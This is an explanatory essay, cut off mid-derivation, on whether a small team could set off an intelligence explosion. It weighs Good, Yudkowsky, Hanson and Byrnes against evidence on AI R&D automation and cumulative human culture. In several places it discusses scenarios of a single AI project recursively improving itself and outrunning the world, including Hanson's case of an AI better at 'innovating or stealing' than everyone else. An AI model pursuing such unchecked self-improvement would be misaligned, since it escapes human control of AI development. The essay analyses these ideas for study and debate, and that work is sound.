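# Could a small team produce an intelligence explosion? Human talent, accumulated knowledge and the pace of AI progress

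## What an intelligence explosion is and what "a small team" could mean

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI systems that improve AI systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put the threshold at years' worth of advances arriving in months or less, though they admit the line is fuzzy. They contrast this with the last few years, when progress has been fast but fairly steady.

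The idea of an intelligence explosion is more than sixty years old, and it has recently become a business plan. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) identifies "closing the loop", meaning AI that builds its own successors, as the core of what the company intends to do.

People who agree that an intelligence explosion could happen still disagree about what it would take. Some think a single brilliant machine, or a few engineers who own one, could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Others think only large and varied populations are good at inventing better AI, because each inventor relies on knowledge that thousands of others found and passed on, so a small group that cut itself off would stall. The disagreement is partly about AI and partly about where human ability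 comes from and how much of it any one person has.

### Good's argument

The classic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes up only a few lines:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
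3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, if it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

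Good can define an ultraintelligent machine as he likes, and designing machines is plainly intellectual work. The weakness is that he compares the machine with "any man", meaning people one at a time. A machine that beats every individual at everything an individual can do will beat every individual at designing machines. But this supports his argument only if an individual can design an ultraintelligent machine. If it takes a community, the machine can outclass each member and still fall short of what they managed together. Good's argument therefore depends on the unstated premise that one sufficiently clever mind can design such machines.

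A great deal depends on how much "far surpass" means, and Good gives no figure. Suppose, for illustration, that a thousand people work for ten years to build the first ultraintelligent machine, a total of 10,000 person-years. A machine that works ten times as fast as the best of them would need a thousand years to repeat the job alone. At ten thousand times the speed, it would need one year. This calculation also favors Good's argument because it treats all hours of work as interchangeable. If the thousand people succeeded because they knew different things and caught each other's mistakes, a faster single worker would not automatically replace them.

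In 1965, Good expected his machine to depend on other people's work and on existing knowledge. He thought a lot of bold talk by many people and a lot of modest building by others would have to come before anyone could draw up a design. The machine has an instructor, who teaches it much as one teaches a child, and it needs a good command of ordinary language so that it can be taught quickly. It can also consult a multimillion-dollar information-retrieval installation.

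In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested that the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times as much, and a "baby Newton" only a small percentage more than that. Once people had schooled this machine and explained to it how it was built, they could have it plan a successor that was bigger and also much more economical. This account treats genius as mostly innate and says little about education. Someone who thinks that much of Newton's power came from the mathematics and astronomy he learned from his predecessors would give education more weight.

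The 1962 essay also uses the word "machine" broadly. Good expected machines to exchange information much faster than human committees, which have to talk, and he thought that with tight enough links, whether there was one machine or several would become a matter of definition. If a million linked machines may count as one mind, the unstated premise is much easier to accept, but it also has much less to do with anything small.

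### The terms in use now

Good's argument relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses the term more strictly, only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and Anthropic adds that it has not reached that point. OpenAI treats self-improvement more as a matter of degree. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes progress toward self-improvement over the year and distinguishes this from a "full" version, which the company does not yet know how to reach safely.

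A loop of this kind need not lead to an explosion. Better computer chips power better tools for designing chips, as Chan and colleagues point out, but this isn't considered an explosion. They think AI may be different because of how much it contributes. If AI systems take over a growing share of research tasks, each advance speeds up a larger part of the work that leads to the next one.

A software intelligence explosion is one that happens on a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start from the day when AI can do every task in AI research and then hold the hardware constant. Further progress has to come from software, which they define broadly to include model architecture, training methods, data, and the "scaffolding" of tools and instructions around a finished model. They don't expect hardware to stand still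 in reality, but they hold it constant because skeptics tend to cite it as the bottleneck. New chips depend on slow physical manufacturing, whereas a better algorithm can run on existing chips almost at once. This version is the most favorable to a small team because it doesn't require building a factory, but it still depends on existing chips, which no small team makes.

An explosion is local if one project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world, and distributed if many actors advance together by trading and copying ideas. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length in 2008 which to expect. In his 1962 essay, Good had imagined something in between, where one machine in America and one in Russia meet at a summit conference and decide to merge.

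An intelligence explosion can be local without being the work of a small team. A company with ten thousand employees and a tenth of the world's AI chips could leave everyone else behind, and the explosion would be completely local. A small team could also set off an explosion that spreads widely. Five people might find the decisive trick and publish it or fail to keep it secret, starting an explosion in which every large laboratory takes part.

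More recent authors mostly describe a workforce rather than Good's single machine. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. They estimate that each year the computing power for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold and the cost of running a system of given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends let the "AI population" grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%.

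This avoids the gap in Good's argument because it doesn't require one mind to be enough. It assumes instead that many AI workers, often copies of the same model, would add up to a research community in roughly the way that many people do.

### Three claims that run together

Someone who says that a small team could produce an intelligence explosion may have any of the following in mind:

a) A single mind could do the work. One sufficiently capable system, or one person, could carry AI research forward without a community of different minds around it.

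b) Only a few people need to take part in the last stage. However many it took to get that far, a handful of humans could see the process through from there.

c) The work needs little inherited knowledge. A clever enough mind could work out most of what it needs for itself, without much help from the techniques, results and data that others piled up before it.

An experiment at Anthropic shows how these can differ. In a project published in April 2026, the company gave a group of agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision) an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about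 a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of compute (computing hardware and processing time). People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, which is where the approach would matter most.

Very few people took part, but several agents worked in parallel and shared their findings as they went, so the result is not evidence that one mind could have done it alone. The agents also relied on a huge amount of inherited knowledge. Anthropic had trained the model behind them on an enormous body of human writing, and they used methods that human researchers had developed over decades. If the same arrangement led to an intelligence explosion, and sharing between agents turned out to be essential, then a few people would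 be enough for the final stage, but a single mind could not do the work, and the work would still require a great deal of inherited knowledge.

Other combinations of these claims are also coherent. Good's baby Newton, once educated, is a single mind with full access to accumulated knowledge. A lone genius who reinvents everything would satisfy all three claims. That case probably gives the phrase "small team" much of its drama, but it is by far the hardest to defend.

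A head count can also mislead because a few people may command an enormous amount of machine labor. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day, where a token is the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, or roughly one working day for a human researcher. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow a factor of ten either way, for a range of 2 million to 200 million.

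The estimate assumes that expert-level AI systems would cost no more to run than present ones, and it counts all of OpenAI's capacity, including what now serves customers. Even at the low end of the range, ten people directing such a workforce would be a small team only in the sense that it included few humans.

### The loop as it runs today

Nobody currently does frontier AI research with ten people. The frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable systems, employ thousands of researchers and run their work in large data centers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. In 1965, Good doubted that anyone would spend more than about £100 million on an ultraintelligent machine. AI already writes most of the code at the frontier developers. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code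 going into Anthropic's main codebase. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for each workday of their own. People still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system.

AI researchers inherit mathematics, published methods, software libraries, training data and good research habits from the generation before them. Researchers, human or artificial, absorb some of this knowledge and use it to think of a change that might improve a model. Then someone has to test the change. OpenAI describes this work as a series of steps that must all go right: researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to measure it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch the bugs, and add the successful ideas to a main model's training run. A failure at any step can delay all the others,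 and each experiment uses compute that could have gone to another.

The chain produces a better AI system, which then returns to the start of the chain as a researcher, or as a few million researchers. Each improvement is usually harder to find than the last, because people tend to pick the easy ones first. Eth and Davidson argue that the outcome depends on whether the added research effort outweighs the added difficulty. If it does, each round goes faster than the one before; otherwise, improvement continues but each round is slower.

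## The case that one small project could do it, and the case against

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) represents this contest between added effort and added difficulty with a single number, k, borrowed from nuclear physics. In an atomic pile, k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The first pile, in Chicago in December 1942, ran at a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that were released later, by the decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough for a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

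For AI, k measures how much further improvement a system finds by using its last improvement. New chip factories add to k slowly, like the delayed neutrons in a nuclear chain reaction, while better code and rented computers add to it quickly, like the prompt neutrons. Yudkowsky thinks an AI could push k far above 1 with the quick gains alone.

If he is wrong and k is below 1, progress fizzles out. Each gain takes exponentially more work than the last, and a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, his yardstick for genius, accomplish little more than one would. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the whole world economy, but no single system contributes more than a small part of the total. He attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson, his opponent in the 2008 debate. One system can pull ahead of everyone else only if k is well above 1. His examples of who might own that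 system include a hedge fund, Google and a government, so he is arguing that one project could do it, though not necessarily a small one.

### The gap between chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a high k comes from human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and he thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better "algorithms" rather than size. Evolution found those algorithms through random mutation and selection, without foresight. If intelligence became steeply harder to improve as it rose, the later steps should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. On his rough dates, the step from Australopithecus to Homo erectus took 3.2 million years, and the step from Homo erectus to modern humans took 1.8 million.

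Three fossils can't settle the question, because nobody knows how much thinking improved from one to the next. Yudkowsky admits this and relies instead on evidence from tools, campfires and throat anatomy, which seem to him to show steady or slightly accelerating progress.

He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with fewer neurons, and extra thinking were worth little, evolution would have shrunk the brain to save energy. Brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. He expects software and hardware to reinforce each other in the same way, but concedes that a fourfold increase in brain size gives almost no idea of how large the returns are.

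Evolution also never used the intelligence of Homo erectus to design Homo sapiens. Yudkowsky emphasized this in the 2008 blog exchange published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He argues that the products of evolution and of people have occasionally improved the process of improvement itself, as sex, writing and science did, but that the process otherwise stayed the same. Scientists have built on earlier discoveries for centuries with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own code would have no such fixed part, and each insight would make it better at finding the next. He expects such an AI either to get stuck early or to set off a cascade of improvements, with little chance of anything in between.

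The obvious alternative explanation for the gap between humans and chimpanzees is that humans talk to each other. There are many more humans than chimpanzees, and they pass on what they learn, so the Moon landing is weak evidence of the power of one human brain. On this view, most of the gain came from crossing a threshold once, when humans became able to pass on knowledge, and an AI with a better brain could not cross it again.

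Yudkowsky replies to this objection over several pages, arguing that humans may be only 1% of the way past the threshold, since speech is slow and AIs could copy whole skills from one to another, like "thousands of mutually telepathic Einsteins". A critic can answer that the first bit of sharing is worth the most. A thousand creatures who pass on 1% of what they learn might outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing, but a thousand who pass on everything might lose to a hundred million who pass on 1%. Yudkowsky responds that the printing press came long after speech and writing and still seems to have brought larger gains than either.

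The rejoinder is a good one, but it doesn't support the idea that one brilliant mind would be enough. If the gains come from better sharing, the AI project needs many minds with different things to share, though it could still involve very few humans. Human cultural evolution also provides more direct evidence than brain sizes do about how much of the gap culture explains.

### Speed, numbers and the efficiency of civilization

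More researchers can't always make up for less time, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone discovered electricity. Computers can run long chains of dependent steps very quickly. Yudkowsky calculates that a nonstop conversation over the past 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would contain about a trillion remarks. An ordinary processor in 2013 could carry out a hundred times that many steps in a day.

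Even so, he doubts that faster hardware will drive an explosion and expects better algorithms to matter more. Fast thinkers may also have to wait for equipment, as astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time. He answers that most laboratories shut down overnight so that people can sleep, which suggests that thinking holds them back more than equipment does. But AI companies don't switch off their data centers at night, so by the same test, equipment at least partly limits AI research, as it does astronomy.

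Yudkowsky thinks large groups of people waste most of their brainpower, and his main example is a chess game. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a World Team. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and five strong players coordinated or advised them. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, so by Yudkowsky's count a team with about 10^18 synapses lost to one man with 10^14. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum during the game, which weakens the evidence a good deal. He also says the team played far better than its strongest individual members, so the game supports the case for large groups about as well as the case for exceptional individuals.

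He sees the same pattern in science, on a larger scale. The number of scientists grew enormously, yet he sees no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Perhaps the problems got harder, or the important discoveries have to come one after another. Either explanation would slow down AI researchers as well. He prefers to blame human institutions. One of his guesses, which he calls the hero theory, is that any organization allows only one to five people to be important, and everyone else senses this and stops trying. He admits that the sociology of science isn't his field. If he is wrong about the cause, adding a million AI researchers could also do little to speed up progress.

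An AI would have to beat the effective thinking that civilization devotes to AI research, and Yudkowsky suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy that much. No project could match the whole of humanity, whose seven billion people, with 10^11 neurons each, a thousand synapses per neuron and a hundred firings a second, perform about 10^26 operations a second. But most people aren't scientists, and most scientists don't work on AI. Those who do must sleep, attend meetings and spend years learning what their colleagues already know.

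He doesn't multiply the deductions together, but an invented example shows how large their combined effect can be. Suppose 100,000 people work on improving AI for a quarter of the hours in the week, and half of their work duplicates someone else's. That is equivalent to 12,500 people working around the clock without duplication, which a project might well match. The deductions exclude the rest of the world's seven billion people as competitors, but the project still depends on them to make chips and run power stations, and they and their ancestors discovered most of what those researchers know.

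By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky also puts the starting point for an explosion well below Good's ultraintelligent machine. Natural selection produced humans even though it couldn't write a paper on computer science. His median guess is that an explosion needs much more than an improved optimizing compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) and much less than a sped-up von Neumann who can follow many lines of research at once.

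### Hanson's toolmakers

Hanson began the debate by imagining a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, use each generation of tools to build the next, and emerge when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance. He points out that tools have always helped people make better tools, but by his count no more than three bursts of such improvement in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

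In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson says the closest real case he could think of was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. They were years ahead, understood what they had and used it themselves, but they lost most of their funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argues that even a trip to the future to see modern software wouldn't have helped them much, because good tools need a few key ideas plus "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

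Yudkowsky attributed the failure of Engelbart's group to a weak feedback loop. He thinks the key factor is how quickly and fully a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability to improve. A mouse helps a programmer a little but doesn't change the programmer's brain. An AI that edits itself does differ from Engelbart's group in this way, but it would still need the thousands of small insights, and would have to buy them or work them out itself.

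Hanson also checked Yudkowsky's account against history. If changes in the process of improvement matter most, the arrival of human culture should have had a much larger effect than farming or industry, but the three transitions look about equally large in Hanson's growth figures. He found it implausible that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and their writing was of little use to farmers. He guesses that farming began when people had gathered enough small tricks for managing plants and animals that they could live in one place.

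### Lumpy innovation

Hanson listed the factors that decide how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others, including one he called "lumpy design". A product is lumpy if its quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smooth if it depends on many small ones.

Suppose AI software could become 1,000 times more efficient. If one trick accounts for the whole gain, a rival without it has software that is 1,000 times less efficient. If the same gain comes from a hundred improvements of about 7% each, a rival who lacks ten of them is behind by only a factor of two, and can copy, buy or rediscover them one at a time. A small team has a realistic chance of getting far ahead of everyone else only in the first case, which is why so much of the dispute is about whether one big insight is still missing.

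Even a very big insight gives a lasting lead only if it stays secret. One trick may leak more easily than a hundred, since a single careless email could reveal it. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson lists leaks, shared standards and dependence on suppliers among the factors that shrink a lead. The first form of life seems to have wiped out every competitor, while farming and industry spread much more evenly. He attributes this difference mainly to information travelling much more easily by then.

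He returned to the subject in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about an economy of emulated human brains. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints the passage. It describes a scenario in which a small team with tiny resources finds a big innovation in AI architecture, which helps it find several more. Within days to months, its AI is better at innovating or stealing than the rest of the world put together. Hanson says this looks like "a super-villain comic book plot". The scenario requires a very powerful set of design ideas that nobody has discovered, and a team that can keep them secret long enough.

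He then gives fifteen reasons for doubt. The central one is that architecture had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research. He thinks brains resemble cities and ecosystems, which depend much more on a mass of capable detail than on the overall plan. He adds that a few geniuses don't produce most research progress, and that humans overtook other primates mainly by sharing culture. Most of the fifteen reasons get less than a sentence. When a reader complained that the sources behind them were much weaker than the assertions, Muehlhauser agreed.

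Rivals can also trade knowledge with each other. Yudkowsky uses this to explain why the most advanced country doesn't pull further and further ahead, even if knowledge breeds more knowledge. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Chimpanzees fell behind humans for good because they couldn't import human genes in the same way.

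AI projects would resemble species if their designs were too different for them to use each other's improvements and the leaders published little. They would resemble countries if their designs were similar and an inventor earned more by selling an improvement than by hoarding it. Yudkowsky leaned toward species, mostly because he expected the returns to be so high that a seven-day lead could become unbeatable. But open-source chess programs had improved faster because their makers shared code, and he wrote that this had moved him significantly toward taking Hanson's picture of distributed progress seriously.

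### Byrnes and the missing method

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, revived the small-team case in 2025, when he said most of his colleagues thought it close to absurd. He believes that large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by imitating human text, are the wrong kind of system and will never found a company and build it into a large business without human help. He thinks someone will eventually find a way for machines to learn that is closer to the brain's and needs surprisingly few resources of any kind.

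He takes the brain as proof that such a method exists. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units with much the same structure, and he regards it as one learning algorithm that starts out more or less blank. About 25,000 genes specify the whole body, including the cortex, so the instructions for it can't be very long. Yet this one design let humans invent farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but nobody can turn any of them into a program that does what it does.

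Byrnes puts numbers on his guess:

- Training a human-level system from scratch would take about one consumer gaming card, and at least 1,000 times less compute than developers were using for LLMs in 2022.
- Once the method looked relevant at all, another 0 to 30 person-years of research would take it to superintelligence. The authors of the *AI 2027* scenario, who start from LLMs, put the same stretch at millions of person-years.
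- The last stretch would last two years at most, and might fit inside a single training run.
- The method might arrive in 5 to 25 years.

This would be an extreme case of lumpy innovation. But Byrnes disagrees with Yudkowsky about what drives the jump. He expects people to make the decisive discovery, and he thinks the critical stage will already be over by the time an AI is excellent at AI research. Recursive self-improvement would only shorten the end of the process. He imagines something more like a million fast copies of von Neumann that share their thoughts than a single machine.

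The natural objection is that, with so much money at stake, someone would have found the method by now. Byrnes agrees that sudden breakthroughs of this sort are rare, but he gives examples of ideas that could have come much earlier, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved in 2025, even though there had been a million-dollar prize for a proof for years.

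Byrnes's critics have a better version of the objection. They say someone will have an incomplete method before anyone has the complete one, and if it is useful, it will attract money and researchers, so the small group will soon have competitors. Byrnes replies that incomplete versions won't be useful. An AI that can't imitate human text has to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, and for most of that process it will be worse than the LLMs people already have. By the time it can do anything they can't, it will be nearly finished. He challenges his critics to name the obstacle that would delay it after that.

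That reply depends on the method being simple, which several readers doubted. One pointed out that quite different LLM designs perform about as well as the standard one, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. Another suspected that much of the brain's recipe develops as the brain grows and isn't written in the genes. Readers also objected to the gaming card, because a brain has around 100 trillion connections, and storing each in a single byte would take thousands of times the card's memory. But compute has become cheap enough to make the idea less strange than it sounds. One critic who expects a slower takeoff estimated that about $200,000 now buys as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, and that the price would fall to about $30,000 in five years.

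Byrnes contrasts LLMs with people who build billion-dollar companies "from scratch", but founders grow up with language, mathematics, law and banks, which took many generations to develop. His AI could read about these things too. Its low training cost would then leave out a large part of what made it capable, because the small team would be relying on what other people had developed.

### What the language models have shown so far

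Byrnes returned to the question of lumpiness in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026). A small team could go nearly all the way before others noticed if researchers get most of the efficiency gains from a new method soon after finding it, but it would get stuck if every method needs thousands of person-years of small improvements. Byrnes concludes that the history of LLMs fits the first pattern better. The switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, made a huge difference in 2017 and 2018. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm have since raised efficiency by a factor of perhaps 10, or about 30% a year. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated faster progress, with the compute needed for a given performance halving every eight months.

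As a check, he uses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 from 2019. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a roughly 600-fold drop in seven years. He suggests this might break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the code to the machines and 8 from better data. He says he is no expert and doesn't regard the analogy as strong evidence. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that he leaves out too much, such as newer training methods that reward a model for correct answers. These let a small model do what a much larger one used to do, which the reader would also count as efficiency.

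Even if Byrnes is right about the lumps, they haven't given small teams an advantage. Google's researchers published the biggest one of the period, the Transformer, and everyone adopted it. The Transformer's advantage also grows with compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could account for less than a tenfold gain in small-scale experiments, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They trace most of the rest to a few changes whose benefits grow with scale. A small team with little compute could therefore have had the right idea and seen little sign that it worked. Byrnes answers that the future method he has in mind would need neither the data nor the compute. He may be right, but then the history of LLMs doesn't provide much evidence for his view either.

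Developments in this period support Hanson on several points. LLMs owe much of their ability to an enormous amount of human writing, which is close to what he meant by a mass of capable detail. The leading projects use similar designs, and those behind catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* compares DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose final training run took 2.8 million hours of chip time, with Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 31 million hours on more powerful chips. MIRI, the institute that published Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the compute needed to match a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025.

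Hanson was also wrong about some important things. He played down architecture, and the Transformer turned out to matter a lot. *The Age of Em* assumes that brain emulation will probably arrive before other forms of human-level AI, which now looks unlikely.

Yudkowsky expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware", and he thought it pointless to forecast AI from the growth of computing power. Companies then built LLMs with vast amounts of hardware. But he also thought an explosion might start if somebody with money applied unprecedented computing power to algorithms that happened to scale, much as the leading companies have done. None of them has moved so far ahead that the others can't catch up, but his claim was about what happens after AI takes over the work of improving AI, and people still direct that work.

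Byrnes's forecast is harder to check because it predicts very little warning. He expects the method to stay obscure and do nothing impressive until shortly before the end. His view of LLMs is easier to test. In 2025 he grouped them with search engines and programming tools as research aids, which is hard to reconcile with how much work OpenAI's researchers were getting from agents by August 2026. He had already acknowledged that February that LLMs could do more than he would have guessed, and he stopped saying that they would plateau. He still holds that they can't build new fields of knowledge on top of one another for years without fresh human data.

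## How human ability came to depend on accumulated culture

Yudkowsky treats the gap between humans and chimpanzees as evidence for the power of better brains. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, and the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and their colleagues, attribute most of the gap to cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that grow over generations beyond what any individual could invent alone. Other animals have traditions, but Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) write in *The cultural niche* that they know of no convincing case where one built up into something complex that a single animal couldn't have learned on its own.

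They accept that the average person is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee at planning, causal reasoning and guessing what others think, but they don't believe this explains how humans, a tropical species, came to live in nearly every habitat on land. Their opponents, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, attribute this spread to what they call "improvisational intelligence", the ability to reason about cause and effect on the spot and so invent traps, weapons and medicines suited to local conditions. In their account, learning from others mostly saves people the effort of inventing the same things again.

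A much cleverer mind could accomplish a lot by itself if Pinker and his allies are right, but it would do badly without access to what other people know if Boyd and his colleagues are right.

### Franklin and the Netsilik

Clever people have repeatedly ended up in places they knew nothing about. In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveler, left Britain to look for the Northwest Passage with two ships, a select crew, an extensive library and food for three years. Ice trapped the expedition at King William Island, in what is now northern Canada. When food ran short, the men set out on foot, and all of them died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tinned food.

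The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived there for almost a thousand years. Their name for the main harbor means "lots of fat". To live there they had to know, among much else, that caribou skins are best in autumn and how to sew them with needles finer than the thread. They also had to know how to burn seal fat in a stone lamp without making soot, and how to find and ambush a seal at its breathing hole. They had no good wood for bows, so they made short bows from driftwood, horn or antler and lashed a web of sinew to the back.

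Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He asked the Netsilik to teach him about clothing, seals and dog sleds, and he went on to complete the Northwest Passage. The comparison is imperfect because Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had six. Still, Franklin's men failed to work out how to live there despite having about two years to do it.

Boyd and colleagues give a better example, the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, who were already skilled at living in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members. Visitors in the 1850s and 1860s found them without kayaks, bows or fish spears, and with snow houses that lacked the long entrance tunnels that keep heat in. They remembered the tools and had strong reasons to want them, but in about forty years they failed to work out how to make them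 again. Around 1862 a group from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow.

### Toddlers and apes

If culture explains most of the gap, young children should differ from apes mainly in how well they learn from others. Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. Some tasks were physical and involved space, quantities and causes, such as keeping track of a hidden reward. Others were social and involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do.

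| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored about twice as high on the social ones. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led on both.

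Some of the detailed results complicate this. The children did better than the chimpanzees on three causal tasks that required a judgment before touching anything. In one, the children used a noise to locate a reward correctly 85% of the time, compared with 61% for the chimpanzees. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the human specialty may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would give individual reasoning a larger role than it has in their preferred explanation. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental growth ahead of them. The results are good evidence about which abilities appear first in human children, but much weaker evidence about how much of an adult's ability comes from culture.

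*Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes a puzzle-box experiment in which Dean and colleagues got a similar result. Solutions that took several steps spread through groups of children, who copied, taught and shared with one another, but not through groups of chimpanzees or capuchin monkeys.

### When copying helps

Boyd and colleagues argue that if copying only saved people the effort of learning for themselves, it would leave a population no better adapted than if nobody copied. When copiers are rare, they do well, because most of the people around them have checked their knowledge against the world. Copying therefore spreads, and copiers increasingly copy other copiers. As conditions change, more of what they pass on is out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers do no better than people who learn on their own, and by then the average person is no better off than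 before copying began.

Culture must therefore also help a population produce knowledge. It can do so by letting people start from a design that already works. Small random changes to a decent bow improve it about half the time, whereas large changes rarely do. Someone who designs a bow from scratch has to get many things right at once. Copying the most successful people also helps, even when the copier doesn't know which of their habits matter. An archer who borrows the shape of one good bow and the sinew plaiting of another may make a better bow than either without inventing anything.

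The keel on Greenland kayaks was invented partly by design and partly by accident. Hunters using the new firearms found that their kayaks veered off course before they had time to aim. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer tried to fix this by trailing a line behind his boat, which failed. He then attached a wooden plate to the stern, imitating a European rudder, but the plate was noisy and kept coming loose. Younger hunters copied him badly and, out of embarrassment, hid their crude versions below the waterline. These versions worked, and hunters refined them over the next fifty years.

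Reasoning alone would sometimes lead people to drop a useful practice. Bitter manioc contains cyanide, and people make it safe by soaking and toasting it for a long time. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020) uses Henrich's point that amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over the years. A clever newcomer who stopped processing the manioc as soon as it tasted fine would save a lot of work but slowly poison their family.

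### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned this idea into a formula for how many people it takes to maintain a skill. He supposes that N people have a skill to different degrees and that each member of the next generation tries to copy the best of them. Most end up less skilled than the person they copied, but a few become more skilled through luck or experiment.

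The derivation uses the Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer upper tail. Its average is a + βε, where a is the location of the peak, β is the spread and ε is about 0.577.

1. The average skill today is a + βε.
2. The best of N people has an expected skill of a + β(ε + ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. More people means a better best person, but each doubling of N adds only 0.69β.
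3. Copies of the best person follow a Gumbel curve with the same spread, and its peak is lower than that person's skill by α, the typical loss in copying. Their average is therefore a + β(ε + ln N) − α + βε.
4. Subtracting today's average gives the change per generation: **−α + β(ε + ln N)**.

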